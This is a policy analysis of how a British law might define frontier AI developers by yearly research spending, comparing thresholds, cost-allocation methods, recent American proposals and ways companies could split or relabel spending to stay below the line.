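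The coding company is the hardest case of the five. Suppose it downloads an open model and spends £130 million on reinforcement learning, with the stated aim of making the model better at programming. It can foresee that a model which reasons better about code will also reason better about other subjects, and that the model will keep most of its existing general abilities. The company's best defence is to rely on the word "enabling" and argue that the original developer enabled the model to do a wide range of tasks, while its own work only improved one of them.

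Accepting that defence would leave out some important work, since much of the recent progress in reasoning came from reinforcement learning on existing models. Goemans and colleagues give the similar example of a third-party coding assistant that is much more capable than its underlying model, and think its provider is best placed to take at least some responsibility for the risk. A drafter who agreed could cover activity that enables "or substantially improves" general abilities.

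Whether the law covers the coding company might depend more on its owner than on its own budget. In June 2026 SpaceX agreed to buy Anysphere, the company behind the coding tool Cursor, for $60 billion, according to Axios' *AI+* (2026). If a law adds up the spending of affiliated companies, a coding business with a small budget can be covered from the day a large AI developer buys it. The sample wording refers only to "an individual or entity", but Ball and Ramakrishnan say elsewhere that closely related companies may need to be treated together, and that courts already have ways to do this when firms split themselves up. A later draft statute by Ball defines an affiliate.

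Whether the definition covers the bank's work depends on how the bank builds its model. If it trains one from scratch on a broad collection of text, so that staff can use it to write code, summarise contracts and draft letters, it is deliberately making a general model, and the definition probably applies. If it adjusts an open model to its own documents, it can make the same defence as the coding company, and with a stronger case, because it aims to make the model familiar with the bank rather than better at reasoning. The distinction is irrelevant to a £120 million project if the threshold is $1 billion, but at £100 million a year the bank would need legal advice on whether the definition applies.

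### Which companies cross the line

Epoch AI has broken down the spending of three AI developers. MiniMax and Z.ai published detailed accounts before listing their shares in January 2026. The figures for Anthropic are estimates based on press reports of its projections near the end of 2025. The figures cover different periods, so the last two rows convert spending on research computing to a yearly rate and then to pounds (£1 = $1.30).

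| $ million, except the last row | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, January to September 2025 | Z.ai, January to June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 4,500 | 53 | 27 |
| Research computing | 4,100 | 142 | 183 |
| Computing to serve customers | 2,700 | 38 | 9 |
| Staff | 2,900, including other costs | 48 | 72 |
| Other costs | – | 86 | 48 |
| **Total spending** | **9,700** | **314** | **312** |
| Research computing at a yearly rate | 4,100 | 189 | 366 |
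| The same in £ million | 3,154 | 146 | 282 |

Anthropic spends far more than $1 billion a year on research computing alone. At an even pace, it would have passed that amount before the end of March 2025. Even if the estimate of its spending were four times too high, the yearly total would still be above $1 billion.

MiniMax and Z.ai are both below $1 billion under any accounting method. Even if all their spending counted as research, including customer service, MiniMax would reach about $419 million a year and Z.ai $624 million. These totals are calculated as if each company kept spending at the same rate for the rest of the year, so they may be too low for growing firms. But to reach $1 billion in total spending, Z.ai would have had to spend $688 million in the second half, more than double what it spent in the first.

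At £100 million a year, all three are in scope, and there is no need to guess about the missing months. MiniMax's nine months of research computing come to £109 million at $1.30, and stay above £100 million unless the pound is worth $1.42 or more. Z.ai's six months come to £141 million and stay above it unless the pound reaches $1.83. (Denain and Wu gave nearly the same research total for MiniMax, $141 million, but for a full year. If that is the right period, the company passes the threshold by the same margin, only later.)

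The gap between the two thresholds could close quickly. If both Chinese companies doubled their spending on research computing every year from the 2025 rates, Z.ai would spend about $1.5 billion in 2027 and MiniMax would spend the same in 2028. A legislator who set the threshold at $1 billion to cover only the largest developers would then have to raise it after two or three years, or accept that it covers more developers.

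The table also shows why it matters to count research separately. Serving customers accounted for $2.7 billion of Anthropic's spending but only $9 million of Z.ai's. As one alternative to their own trigger, Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest counting only compute spending. This would avoid arguments about researchers' pay but would have to exclude the computing used to serve customers.

### The same sum per model and per year

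£100 million a year is a much lower bar than £100 million per model, especially if the model test counts only final training runs. Suppose a developer spends *R* on research computing in a year, puts a share *s* of it into final runs, and releases *n* models whose runs cost the same. Each run then costs *sR/n*. For each run to reach a threshold *T*, the developer's yearly research computing must be

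*R = nT/s*

In 2024 OpenAI put about a tenth of its research computing into final training runs. A developer with that share and four equal models a year could spend £4 billion on research computing before any model reached £100 million. With MiniMax's share of 22.6%, the figure is about £1.8 billion. Real models vary in size, so a developer that puts most of its money into one flagship would come into scope sooner. But even a developer with a single model a year could spend £1 billion at OpenAI's share, or £442 million at MiniMax's, before coming into scope. A yearly test would cover each of these developers as soon as it had spent £100 million.

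A test based on yearly spending and one based on a model's cost give closer results if the model's cost includes its failed runs and experiments. A developer that makes one model a year will then have roughly the same total under either test. The remaining difference comes mainly from how many models a developer makes and how long each one takes.

A yearly spending test can be more lenient than a per-model test when training spans two calendar years. A company might train a single £150 million model from October to March, spending evenly and doing no other research. A per-model test would cover the company, but a calendar-year test would not, because only £75 million of the spending falls in each year. Counting spending over any 12 consecutive months would cover it. So would a longer period with a proportionately higher threshold, if the company kept spending at the same pace.

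Under the sample wording, a developer remains in scope through the first year in which its spending falls below the threshold. For example, a developer that spends $1.2 billion in 2026 and $300 million in every later year remains in scope throughout 2027 because of its 2026 spending, and leaves on 1 January 2028. As under Michigan's bill, people may still be using its old models when it leaves. A law could keep some duties in force for as long as a developer offers or stores a model it made while covered.

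The phrase "plans to spend" brings a new developer into scope before it has spent the money. A yearly budget is probably easier to check than the expected cost of a model, because most companies have a board-approved budget. But the law would need to specify what happens when a plan falls through. Under the current wording, a company that plans to spend $1.1 billion but raises only half of it from investors is still covered, even though it can't carry out the plan.

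The two kinds of test also cover different things. A model test might cover only a developer's one expensive model and exempt its cheaper ones. A developer test can cover everything the company does, including a £2 million model and the security of its offices. This broader coverage is an advantage if the danger comes from the company as a whole, but it is excessive if the law requires a long safety report for every small model the company releases. A drafter can avoid this by making the heavier duties depend on what a model can do.

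The yearly test seems better for a British law meant to find companies with the resources to work at the frontier, partly because it counts research that never leads to a release. But it should not simply reuse the £100 million figure from the other test. That is about $130 million, roughly an eighth of the sum in the American proposal, and would cover far more than the handful of companies that ministers have said they want to regulate.

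### Dangerous work below the line

Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that regulating only the biggest spenders will not be enough if models well behind the frontier become able to help with a biological weapon. They think regulating them would still be necessary, because the leading companies would continue to meet new risks first, such as more sophisticated deception by models during training. They say they have no very good answer for how to regulate everyone else.

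They suggest that if only a manageable number of firms made the dangerous systems, a second set of company rules could cover them. If the systems spread more widely, governments might consider strict limits on owning or using powerful models, but these would threaten personal liberty and might not work without close international cooperation. They are more comfortable with large investments in protecting critical infrastructure, which would probably involve using frontier models for defence.

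The concession matters more at $1 billion than at £100 million, because the higher figure leaves out companies the size of MiniMax and Z.ai. Lowering the threshold helps only up to a point, since a developer can fine-tune an open model cheaply enough to stay below either figure. Goemans and colleagues list open models and scattered development as the first limit of regulating organisations, because no single company is then responsible for the result. They treat company rules as a foundation and would add rules for systems built on top of models, and possibly for cloud providers. They also worry that licences or other entry requirements would favour established firms. A spending threshold reduces that worry by exempting newcomers until they are large, but it also exempts newcomers that are dangerous.

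### Later proposals and criticisms

Two American proposals from 2026 use company spending in similar ways, but neither relies on it alone. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), published in June, would cover developers whose models need more than 10^25 FLOP to train and who either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. A month later, members of both parties introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives. It would create two tiers of large developer, both limited to companies that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 FLOP.

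| Proposal | Spending threshold | Revenue threshold | How they combine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball and Ramakrishnan | Over $1 billion in a calendar year | None | Spending alone |
| Anthropic's framework | Over $1 billion a year | Over $500 million a year | Either |
| FRONTIER Act, large developer | At least $1 billion in 36 months | Over $50 million in 36 months | Both |
| FRONTIER Act, very large developer | At least $10 billion in 36 months | Over $5 billion in 36 months | Both |

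The Act's lower tier is less demanding than it looks, since $1 billion over 36 months averages $333 million a year. At its 2025 rate, Z.ai would spend about $1.1 billion on research computing alone over three years. Its revenue would also be high enough, but it would still need a model above 10^26 FLOP. MiniMax's three-year total would be only $568 million. At their 2025 rates, neither company would have met the spending or the revenue condition in Anthropic's framework.

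The longer window also keeps developers in scope for longer. The company that spent $1.2 billion in 2026 and $300 million a year afterwards would leave the large tier on 1 December 2029 if it spent evenly and met the other conditions. Under the calendar-year wording, it would have left almost two years earlier. Large developers would have to publish a safety framework, follow it and pay for a yearly audit. Very large ones would also need a licensed outside body to judge whether their precautions were good enough. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) confirms that developers in each tier must also meet the duties of the tiers below.

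King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, supports the Act but objects to its requirement that developers meet both a revenue condition and a spending condition. A research company could spend well over $10 billion before selling anything and still avoid the outside assessment. Under the Act's wording, it would also avoid the lower tier, because its revenue would be less than $50 million. It would have only the basic duties, such as publishing a report on each new frontier model and reporting serious incidents. King wants either condition to be enough, as it already is in Anthropic's framework. Ball and Ramakrishnan's wording does not have this problem.

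King also objects that officials could raise the Act's compute threshold but not lower it, even if developers learned to build equally capable models with less compute. The same restriction applies to the Act's spending thresholds. If research became cheaper, developers doing equally dangerous work could fall outside the Act, and only Congress could bring them back.

A cosponsor quoted by the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte defends the link to research spending, saying it lets smaller innovators build products without federal red tape. Anthropic has shown lawmakers its own draft bill, which a spokesperson said represents the framework's proposals. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called that bill "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. In late November, Tam noted in *United States*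 that none of the federal proposals had become law. LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists the FRONTIER Act as pending in a House committee.

The Act defines spending differently from Ball and Ramakrishnan, in a way that matters to other industries. It counts money "attributable to artificial intelligence development, training, fine-tuning, modification, security, or evaluation", however the company accounts for it, so capitalised costs are included. The definition covers any kind of AI, so spending on fraud detectors and recommendation systems counts, as does spending on safety testing. The compute condition excludes a company that has never trained a frontier model, but not one that has trained a single such model and spends heavily on other AI.

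A social media group might spend $150 million on one model above 10^26 FLOP and $400 million a year on recommendations. Over three years, the Act would count all $1.35 billion and treat the group as a large frontier developer if its revenue was high enough. Ball and Ramakrishnan's definition would count only the $150 million.

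## Where frontier development and ordinary AI spending overlap

All of these definitions assume that a company can say how much of its AI spending went to research. Published accounts often don't show this. AI developers train models and serve customers on the same chips, and some of their work, such as learning from how customers use a product, is both research and service. Businesses that only use AI can now spend as much on it as a small developer does, and their invoices may look just like those for research.

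### What developers' accounts show

Anthropic had to publish a prospectus before it sold shares to the public in November 2026, so its finances are unusually visible. Josh You reports in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that the company spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter, up from $433 million in all of 2023. The third-quarter total covers every use of the chips.

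The prospectus also breaks down the company's costs by purpose. Cost of revenue is mainly the cost of running its model, Claude, for paying customers. Research and development is mostly compute for training and experiments. Sales and marketing is a third category. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* compares the two sets of figures to estimate where the compute went.

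| $ billion | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Compute and infrastructure, all uses | 2.33 | 8.95 |
| Serving paying customers | 1.02 | 2.38 |
| Free access to Claude, at most | 0.12 | 0.64 |
| Training, research and internal use, at least | 1.20 | 5.93 |

The first two rows are Anthropic's figures and the last two are estimates. The bottom row is what remains after subtracting the others, so it includes ordinary office use, such as an Anthropic lawyer asking Claude to check a contract. The prospectus separates the cost of research from the cost of serving customers, but an outsider can't use it to check the split, because Anthropic describes its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads" and does not disclose how it divides the cost.

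Dagens PS's *AI-jätten satsar 9 100 miljarder*, citing the Financial Times, reports that about 25% of Anthropic's compute serves paying customers and that the rest goes to research and training. The 25% is close to the estimate above, but the rest also includes free access, which may have taken up to 7% of the compute, and an unknown amount of office work. Such figures can therefore overstate the share used for research and training.

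None of this affects whether Anthropic would pass a £100 million threshold. At $1.30 to the pound, it would stay below only if research made up less than 1.5% of its compute spending in those six months. The split matters for smaller developers. Suppose one spends £160 million on compute, and 55% of that counts as research under one reasonable method but 70% under another. Its research compute then costs either £88 million or £112 million, which fall on either side of the threshold.

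A regulator could not solve this with a standard percentage, because the share of compute used for research varies too much between developers. By Epoch AI's figures, OpenAI used about half of its compute for research in 2025, while MiniMax used 79% and Z.ai used 95%. The share also changes quickly within a company. Dwarkesh notes in *Why compute might get 10x more expensive in coming years* that only about a quarter of OpenAI's compute spending went to inference in 2024, so about three quarters went to research that year.

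OpenAI has postponed its share sale, but its audited 2025 accounts became public through the journalist Ed Zitron and were verified by the Financial Times, according to capefearadvisors in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. They show costs of $34 billion against revenue of $13.07 billion. Close to half of total costs, and about 81% of the cost of revenue, went to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest supplier of compute. If all the money paid to Microsoft had been for serving customers, the cost of revenue would have been about $20 billion, or roughly one and a half times revenue. A good part of that money probably paid for research instead, but a list of payments by supplier doesn't show how much.

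Frontier AI spending is even harder to isolate at large technology groups. Alphabet, Google's parent company, defines its research and development expense as mainly the pay of engineers and technical staff who work on new and existing products, along with depreciation and outside services. The total covers phones and maps as well as Gemini, Google's main AI model. Alphabet reports some shared AI research, including the development of its general models, separately from the results of its business units, but in the same line as corporate overheads and some legal fines.

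A group's investment in chips is no better a measure. Dagens PS reports that Alphabet plans to invest around 2,000 billion kronor, or roughly $200 billion, in 2026. Some of Alphabet's data centres serve other companies, including Anthropic. SpaceX develops its own models and also rents Nvidia chips to Anthropic, for about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery. If a law counted both SpaceX's purchase of those chips and Anthropic's rent, it would count the same machines twice and attribute Anthropic's research to SpaceX.

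Industry codes don't distinguish frontier developers from other software companies either. The cover of Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) lists the company's code as 7372, prepackaged software, which is the same code a firm selling a payroll program would use.

Long-term contracts are just as hard to classify as frontier development or ordinary AI spending, and they would matter under a test based on what a company plans to spend. Anthropic has committed to pay about $895.4 billion over the coming years, and Financial Express reports that "substantially all" of it is for compute and infrastructure. The company can use the chips for training or to serve customers, and it may not decide which until the week they arrive.

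### Dividing the cost of shared chips

A developer that knows which job ran on every chip must still decide what cost to assign to each hour. Anthropic spent $5.0 billion, about half of its third-quarter compute bill, on chips it had rented at short notice. The company said this "currently costs significantly more" than similar compute under multi-year contracts (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*).

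Suppose a smaller developer rents 40 million chip-hours on a long contract at £2 each and another 20 million at short notice at £4, for a total of £160 million. Research uses 36 million of the 60 million hours. That research costs £96 million at the average price, £72 million if the accountants assign it the cheaper hours first, and £112 million if they assign it the more expensive hours first.

There is no obviously correct way to divide the cost of expensive computing hours between research and serving customers. Anthropic orders most of its capacity 12 to 18 months ahead and rents more at short notice when demand exceeds it. A developer in that position could attribute the expensive hours to its customers. But it could also have avoided them by postponing some experiments, so research caused them just as much. Valuing every hour at one published market price, as SB 1047 would have done,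 removes the choice of which use to assign the expensive hours to.

Customer demand also rises and falls during the day. Suppose a developer's chips cost £200 million a year. Customers need 60% of them for half of each day and 20% for the other half, and research uses the rest. Customers use 40% of the chips on average, so if the developer divides the bill by use, research costs £120 million. But the developer would need 60% of the chips for its busiest hours even if it did no research. If research is charged only for the additional 40%, it costs £80 million.

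Dividing costs by use is the better rule for a legal threshold because it relies on records of what happened. The extra-cost method requires estimating how many chips the company would have bought if it did no frontier development. The extra cost can also be close to zero. According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic owes Google and Amazon large minimum payments regardless of how much of their computing it uses. An additional experiment on chips it has already reserved therefore adds very little to its bill.

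Staff costs raise the same problem on a smaller scale, since an engineer who keeps a cluster running helps everyone who uses it. Some staff costs also don't depend on how much work anyone did. In its third quarter, Anthropic recorded $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for a programme that matches donations. If a developer counted part of such a charge as research spending, along with researchers' pay, its research spending would rise even if it ran no more experiments.

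### Inference as a research cost

AI developers run much of their inference for internal use rather than for customers. One common use is generating training data. A model answers a large set of questions, a program or another model discards the bad answers, and the developer trains on the rest.

The cost of model-generated data depends heavily on who generates it. Tom's Hardware estimates that in the first half of 2026, Anthropic kept about 85 cents of every dollar of revenue after the cost of serving customers. If a startup bought £120 million of model output at prices with that margin to develop its own model, it would pass a £100 million threshold. Anthropic could produce the same amount of output for about £18 million. A rule based on what each company paid would therefore count much more research spending for the startup, even if both did the same research.

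Counting chip-hours would be fairer, but the startup doesn't know how many its supplier used. The law could instead value a developer's internal use at the price it charges customers. That would treat the two companies alike, but Anthropic's figure would then include a profit margin unrelated to research. This may be acceptable for a threshold, which only has to sort companies into two groups.

#### Learning from customers

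A product can also produce training data while people use it. When a coding assistant suggests a change to a program, the programmer accepts, edits or deletes it. The developer can record that choice and later train the model to make more suggestions like the accepted ones. The customer has already paid for the suggestion, so the developer's only new costs are sorting the records and running the training. Paying experts to judge the same suggestions might have cost the developer millions of pounds.

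Under a spending test, a developer with millions of users could therefore appear to do less research than one that has to buy its data. Yet counting all customer inference as research would be worse. If a company spent £300 million a year answering customers and trained on some of the records, the full £300 million would count as research spending, even though the company would have run nearly all of that inference anyway.

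Developers also run experiments on their customers, for example by sending some requests to a new version of a model and comparing the results with the old version's. If 5% of that £300 million goes to such comparisons, £15 million of computing both serves customers and tests the model. Free products are also hard to classify, because a developer might offer one largely to collect examples. Free access to Claude may have cost Anthropic as much as $640 million in six months.

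A workable convention would classify inference as service when a customer requested the output, whether or not they paid, and as research when only the developer wanted it, to make training data or test a model. This would undercount research spending by the developers that learn most from their users, but an auditor could apply it without guessing at anyone's motives.

#### Agents that do research

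AI agents make inference a much larger part of research because they do work that developers used to pay people for. Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's code in September 2026, according to Financial Express. That figure doesn't measure Claude's share of the research, because a change to the billing system counts as much as a change to a training run, and writing the code for an experiment is often easier than deciding which experiment to run.

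Anthropic also expects AI to speed up the research. In its amended prospectus, the company warns investors that it "may imminently meet" its own definition of AI dramatically accelerating progress. Rijo explains that meeting this definition would trigger extra safety rules. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi interprets the core of the business plan as "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI.

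A spending test could fail badly if it counts wages and training compute but leaves out inference, because a laboratory could then drop below the threshold by automating its research. For example, a laboratory might spend £60 million on researchers' pay and £60 million on training and experiments, then replace half its researchers with agents that cost just as much to run. Its research would still cost £120 million, but the test would count only £90 million because the £30 million spent running the agents is inference.

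Counting the agents' inference fixes that example, but it does not help if the agents are much cheaper than the people they replace. If they cost £5 million instead of £30 million, the same amount of research totals £95 million even under the broadest possible rule. Sensible developers would probably spend the savings on more experiments, which would push the total back up, but they would not have to.

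The law should at least count inference whenever its purpose is to develop a model, whether the output is training data, code or a plan for an experiment. Developers would need to label jobs when they start them, since a job's purpose is hard to reconstruct a year later. This may take less work than it sounds, because developers may already have records they can use. Anthropic says that customers want more compute than it has, so someone must already be deciding which work gets the chips, and records of those decisions could supply many of the labels.

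Some jobs would remain mixed, such as an agent speeding up software that both the training runs and customer service depend on. The simplest treatment is to split the cost of these jobs in the same proportion as the cost of clearly labelled ones. If the clearly labelled computing consists of £70 million for research and £30 million for service, then £7 million of a further £10 million in mixed work would count as research.

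### The size of ordinary AI bills

About 250 customers each brought Anthropic at least $10 million of revenue in the 12 months to September 2026, and more than 1,900 brought at least $1 million. A $10 million bill is a thirteenth of £100 million, but it covers only one supplier, and these bills have grown quickly. Anthropic's net revenue retention, which compares existing customers' current spending with their earlier spending, was about 900%. A customer whose bill grew ninefold from $15 million would pay $135 million, or £104 million.

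Growth like that probably can't last. Hindustan Times' *Don’t expect supersize profits from Anthropic any time soon* reports that companies of all kinds have begun to watch their AI spending and set limits for their engineers. Uber apparently used up a year's AI budget in four months and then capped use at $1,500 per employee per month, according to R&D World. Walmart set similar caps.

Even with a cap of $1,500 a month per employee, about 7,200 employees could spend £100 million a year. Uber's overrun suggests that ordinary AI bills can be as hard to forecast as the cost of a training run.

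A few ordinary businesses have AI budgets far above the threshold. JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, said in October 2025 that the bank spends about $2 billion a year on AI, including for fraud detection, marketing and customer service. That is about 15 times the threshold, so a test that counted all AI spending would cover the bank.

Some of these companies train models as well as buy access to them. Walmart announced in 2024 that it had built a set of language models for retail, called Wallaby, using its own data. An AI budget at such a company can therefore include subscriptions for staff, payments for each use of a model, and chips for training.

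Bills for AI services don't separate frontier development from ordinary use very well. Much of Anthropic's growth comes from businesses that use Claude to write software and handle office work, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*, and many of them pay by the token. A token costs the same whether the code is for a payroll system or a training run. More than half of the customers worth at least $100,000 a year used both Anthropic's own applications and the platform companies use to build Claude into their products. Almost half of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came through the cloud businesses of Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft, so a customer's AI and data storage costs may appear on the same invoice.

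Some of the largest buyers of AI products are AI developers themselves. Meta and Microsoft were among the technology companies that spent billions of dollars on Anthropic's products. Anthropic charges Meta in the same way whether an engineer uses Claude to improve an advertising system, which is ordinary business use, or to write training code for Meta's next model, which is frontier research with a rival's product.

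Meta and Microsoft have since encouraged their staff to use tools developed in-house. A company that makes this change pays its supplier less and spends more on building and running its own model, so its research spending can rise even if its programmers keep writing the same software.

### Five cases, from ordinary to frontier

Each of these five invented companies spends more than £100 million a year on AI.

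A retailer pays £125 million for AI assistants and coding agents, and the agents write stock-control software. The retailer is an ordinary user because none of the money goes towards developing a model. It would still cross the threshold if the law counted all AI spending, and it might do so if the law adopted the American tax rule that treats software development as research.

**An insurer** spends £112 million on agents that process claims and £8 million on fine-tuning an open model to read its own forms. Unlike the retailer, the insurer does develop a model, but the £8 million it spends on this is far below the threshold, however capable the model turns out to be. The law would have to avoid treating the whole £120 million programme as a single project, which the American research credit can do when most of a project is experimental.

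A company that sells a coding assistant spends £170 million on compute. Of this, £45 million goes on further training of an open model, and £35 million on having the model attempt old programming tasks overnight to produce training examples. The other £90 million goes on answering customers, and the company trains on the records of about a third of those answers. If all the training counts as work on a general model, which is debatable, the spending that serves only research is £80 million. Including the answers that became training data brings the total to about £110 million.

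Even perfect accounts wouldn't settle whether the company is covered in this case, because the dispute is about whether an answer that a customer asked for can also be research. Under the convention suggested above, it can't, and the company stays out. But the reason for that convention is that it is easy to apply. The company might learn more from its customers' £30 million of answers than from its own £35 million of practice tasks, so a legislator who cared most about the resulting model could reasonably count those answers as research.

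**A small research company** spends £125 million on the same agents as the retailer, from the same supplier. Its agents look for better ways to train large models and test their ideas on tiny ones, which cost another £3 million to train. It sells the methods to frontier developers. The agents' work puts the company on the frontier side, even though it will never train a large model itself. A regulator couldn't tell it from the retailer by its invoices, and would have to look at its project records or its contracts with developers. A per-model threshold would miss it, as would a yearly threshold that left out inference.

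A frontier developer spends £400 million on compute in a year, including £180 million on chips used only to pretrain and test a general-purpose model. It uses the remaining chips for experiments, customers and its own staff, often within the same hour. The £180 million is enough to settle whether the threshold is met, so a regulator doesn't need to ask how the developer divided the other £220 million.

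## How developers could keep spending out of the count

A developer that spends £110 million on research might get below a £100 million threshold by rearranging its accounts, but one that spends billions can't. Casper and colleagues warn that loose counting rules would give developers a strong incentive for "creative compliance", which means following the letter of a rule while defeating its purpose. Some of the methods below involve false statements, but most are ordinary business decisions that matter only because a legal duty depends on the spending total. A regulator can stop those decisions only if the law has a rule against them, and each rule also burdens firms that aren't trying to avoid the threshold.

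### Relabelling the costs of a £165 million model

Relabelling means moving a cost into another accounting category without changing the activity. The hypothetical model with technical costs of £165 million shows how much spending can be relabelled.

| Cost in £ million | Spent | Reported | What the developer does with the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final pretraining run | 60 | 60 | – |
| Post-training | 20 | 20 | – |
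| Purchased human data | 10 | 10 | – |
| Small experiments | 30 | 0 | Charges it to general research |
| Synthetic data and a teacher model | 20 | 0 | Charges it to another project |
| Failed and discarded runs | 25 | 0 | Leaves it out |
| **Total** | **165** | **90** | |

The reported cost is £90 million, and the model has not changed. The developer could defend each entry. The experiments may well help later models, another team may also use the teacher model, and the Frontier Model Forum would leave out discarded runs.

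This developer needs all three changes to get below the threshold. Any two of them leave the total at £110 million or more, so a law that blocked just one would keep the model in scope. For a developer whose own chips cost 40% less than rented ones, technical costs start at £103 million, and any one of the changes is enough.

The best answer is probably a reconciliation rule, under which the developer would list all its spending on computing and data for the year, assign every pound to a model, a service or a named exemption, and show that the parts add up to the total in its audited accounts. It could still charge £30 million to general research, but it would then have to divide that sum among its models in proportion to what each cost to train. If its only other model cost £40 million to train, against £80 million for this one, two-thirds of the £30 million would count towards this model.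 Charging costs to general research therefore couldn't bring the reported cost below £155 million. Dividing by training cost also stops a developer from greatly reducing this model's share by adding a dozen tiny models.

Honest firms would have to keep more records, and some would be regulated that otherwise wouldn't be. A developer that spent £95 million on a model and also ran a separate programme of basic research could go over the threshold because of work that never helped the model. Casper and colleagues accept that basic research will remain a grey area, and rely on written justifications to keep developers honest about it.

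A yearly developer-level test makes all three changes ineffective without any such rule, because it adds up the company's research spending across all projects. Developers would still have an incentive to move costs out of research altogether.

### Research charged to products, operations or customers

Suppose a developer spends £125 million on research in a year. It books £12 million of this as operations, for the engineers who keep the training cluster running, £10 million as customer service, for experiments on live users, and £8 million as product engineering, for its researchers' software. That leaves £95 million recorded as research spending.

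Some definitions of development would make it easier for developers to keep spending out of the count. Casper and colleagues define development as curating data, training models, building the software around them and testing, and they expressly exclude human labour, operations and hardware purchases. They want to count technical costs, but a statute that copied the exclusion of operations would give developers a reason to label more of their spending as operations.

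The U.S. House text of the FRONTIER Act is worded better because it tests what a cost is "attributable to", so the name of a department or budget line makes no difference. The regulator still has to decide what each cost is attributable to. Labels that staff attach to computing jobs at launch would help, provided an auditor can pick jobs at random and compare the label with the code that ran.

The law also needs a default for jobs without a label. If they count as research, nobody gains by keeping poor records. But a company with £94 million of research and £8 million of unlabelled office use would come into scope at £102 million, even if it had only been careless. Letting companies correct their records before any duty begins would remove most of that unfairness.

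### One project split into several models

Under a model-level test, a developer can stay below the threshold by dividing the work among several models instead of dividing its accounts. It might train three specialist models for £60 million each, one for code, one for science and one for conversation, and sell them as a single product that sends each question to the right model. The product would cost £180 million to develop, but each model would fall below a £100 million threshold.

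A drafter could add together the spending on models that a developer offers or uses as one system. That would sometimes combine models that have little to do with each other, such as a chatbot and the speech recogniser that lets people talk to it. Limiting the rule to general-purpose models would leave the recogniser out.

The other way to split a project is over time. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) describes a developer that has a model below a compute threshold and wants a better one. Training a new model from scratch would exceed the threshold, so the developer gives the old model a large amount of further training and calls this fine-tuning. Under a £100 million spending threshold, a developer could similarly spend £80 million on a model and another £30 million on "fine-tuning" it. If the law counted the two stages separately, neither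 would reach the threshold.

Pistillo and Villalobos would count fine-tuning once it exceeds 15% of the compute used for the original training, whether in one round or several. They get the figure from a scaling law, a formula that predicts how a model's average error falls as training compute grows. In the results they use, error varies by about 1% by chance, so a fall of 2% is the smallest they can treat as real. Error falls with compute raised to the power 0.15, and the compute needed for a 2% fall is therefore

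0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144

times the original, an increase of 14.4%, which they round up. For the £80 million model, a comparable rule in money would begin at £12 million. The £30 million would count, and so would three rounds of £10 million.

The exemption below 15% protects many people. Pistillo and Villalobos found more than 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama models on one website, and fine-tuning typically costs less than 1% as much as pretraining. But the exemption would also let a developer spend just under £100 million on a model and almost £15 million more on fine-tuning without passing the threshold.

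A more serious weakness is that the 15% figure comes from average error in pretraining. Reinforcement learning can improve particular skills with much less compute, as it did for Xiaomi's model. Pistillo and Villalobos also cite a method that greatly improved performance with 0.1% to 1% of the original compute. A 15% rule makes it harder to disguise a large training run as fine-tuning, but it doesn't cover improvements that need little compute.

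California's SB 53 sets no minimum size for later modifications. According to the text on Counsel Stack, it counts "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" together with the original run, as New York's amended Act does. This is a good model for a rule against splitting a project over time, but it doesn't say who must have trained the original. If a spending test used the same wording, a startup that spent £50,000 adapting a £150 million open model could be responsible for the whole £150 million. Adding the 15% rule would mean the startup had to spend more than £22.5 million first.

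### Affiliates, partners and open checkpoints

A developer could also split the £165 million project among three companies with the same owner. One runs the experiments, another makes the data and the third trains the model, and each spends £55 million.

The usual answer is an aggregation rule, which adds together the spending of related companies. SB 53 applies one to revenue, covering a developer "together with its affiliates". A spending test could use the same words, but it would have to define "affiliate" carefully. The FRONTIER Act defines an affiliate as an entity that controls, is controlled by, or shares a controller with another entity "through an intermediary". Read literally, that definition leaves out a subsidiary that the parent owns directly.

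The law would also need to define control. Ball and Ramakrishnan point to American banking law, under which a company controls a bank if it holds at least 25% of any class of voting shares or can choose most of the directors. The Federal Reserve can also find that a company has a controlling influence when it meets neither test. This discretion is useful for AI, because an investor with 20% of the votes may also supply all of a developer's chips. But a fixed percentage can group unrelated companies. If an investment fund holds 30% of the voting shares in each of two startups that spend £60 million each and have never shared any code, the test would count them as one developer spending £120 million. The law could count the startups separately if they show that they share no models, data, researchers or computing.

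Ball and Ramakrishnan also cite three doctrines that American courts use against companies that divide themselves up:

- Veil piercing lets a court hold owners responsible for a company's debts when the company is a sham.
- Substantive consolidation lets a bankruptcy court pool the assets and debts of related companies.
- The integrated enterprise test in labour law treats companies as one employer if they share ownership, management, operations and control of staff relations.

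Courts don't readily apply these doctrines. In *Walkovszky v. Carlton*, which Ball and Ramakrishnan cite, a man had divided a taxi business into ten companies with two cabs each, and New York's highest court found the complaint insufficient to make him personally liable. In *Owens Corning*, another of their examples, the appeals court refused to consolidate. British courts are even more reluctant. In *Prest v Petrodel* (2013), the Supreme Court limited veil piercing to people who use a company to evade a duty they already have. A developer that splits up before it reaches the threshold has no duty yet, so a British statute would need its own aggregation rule.

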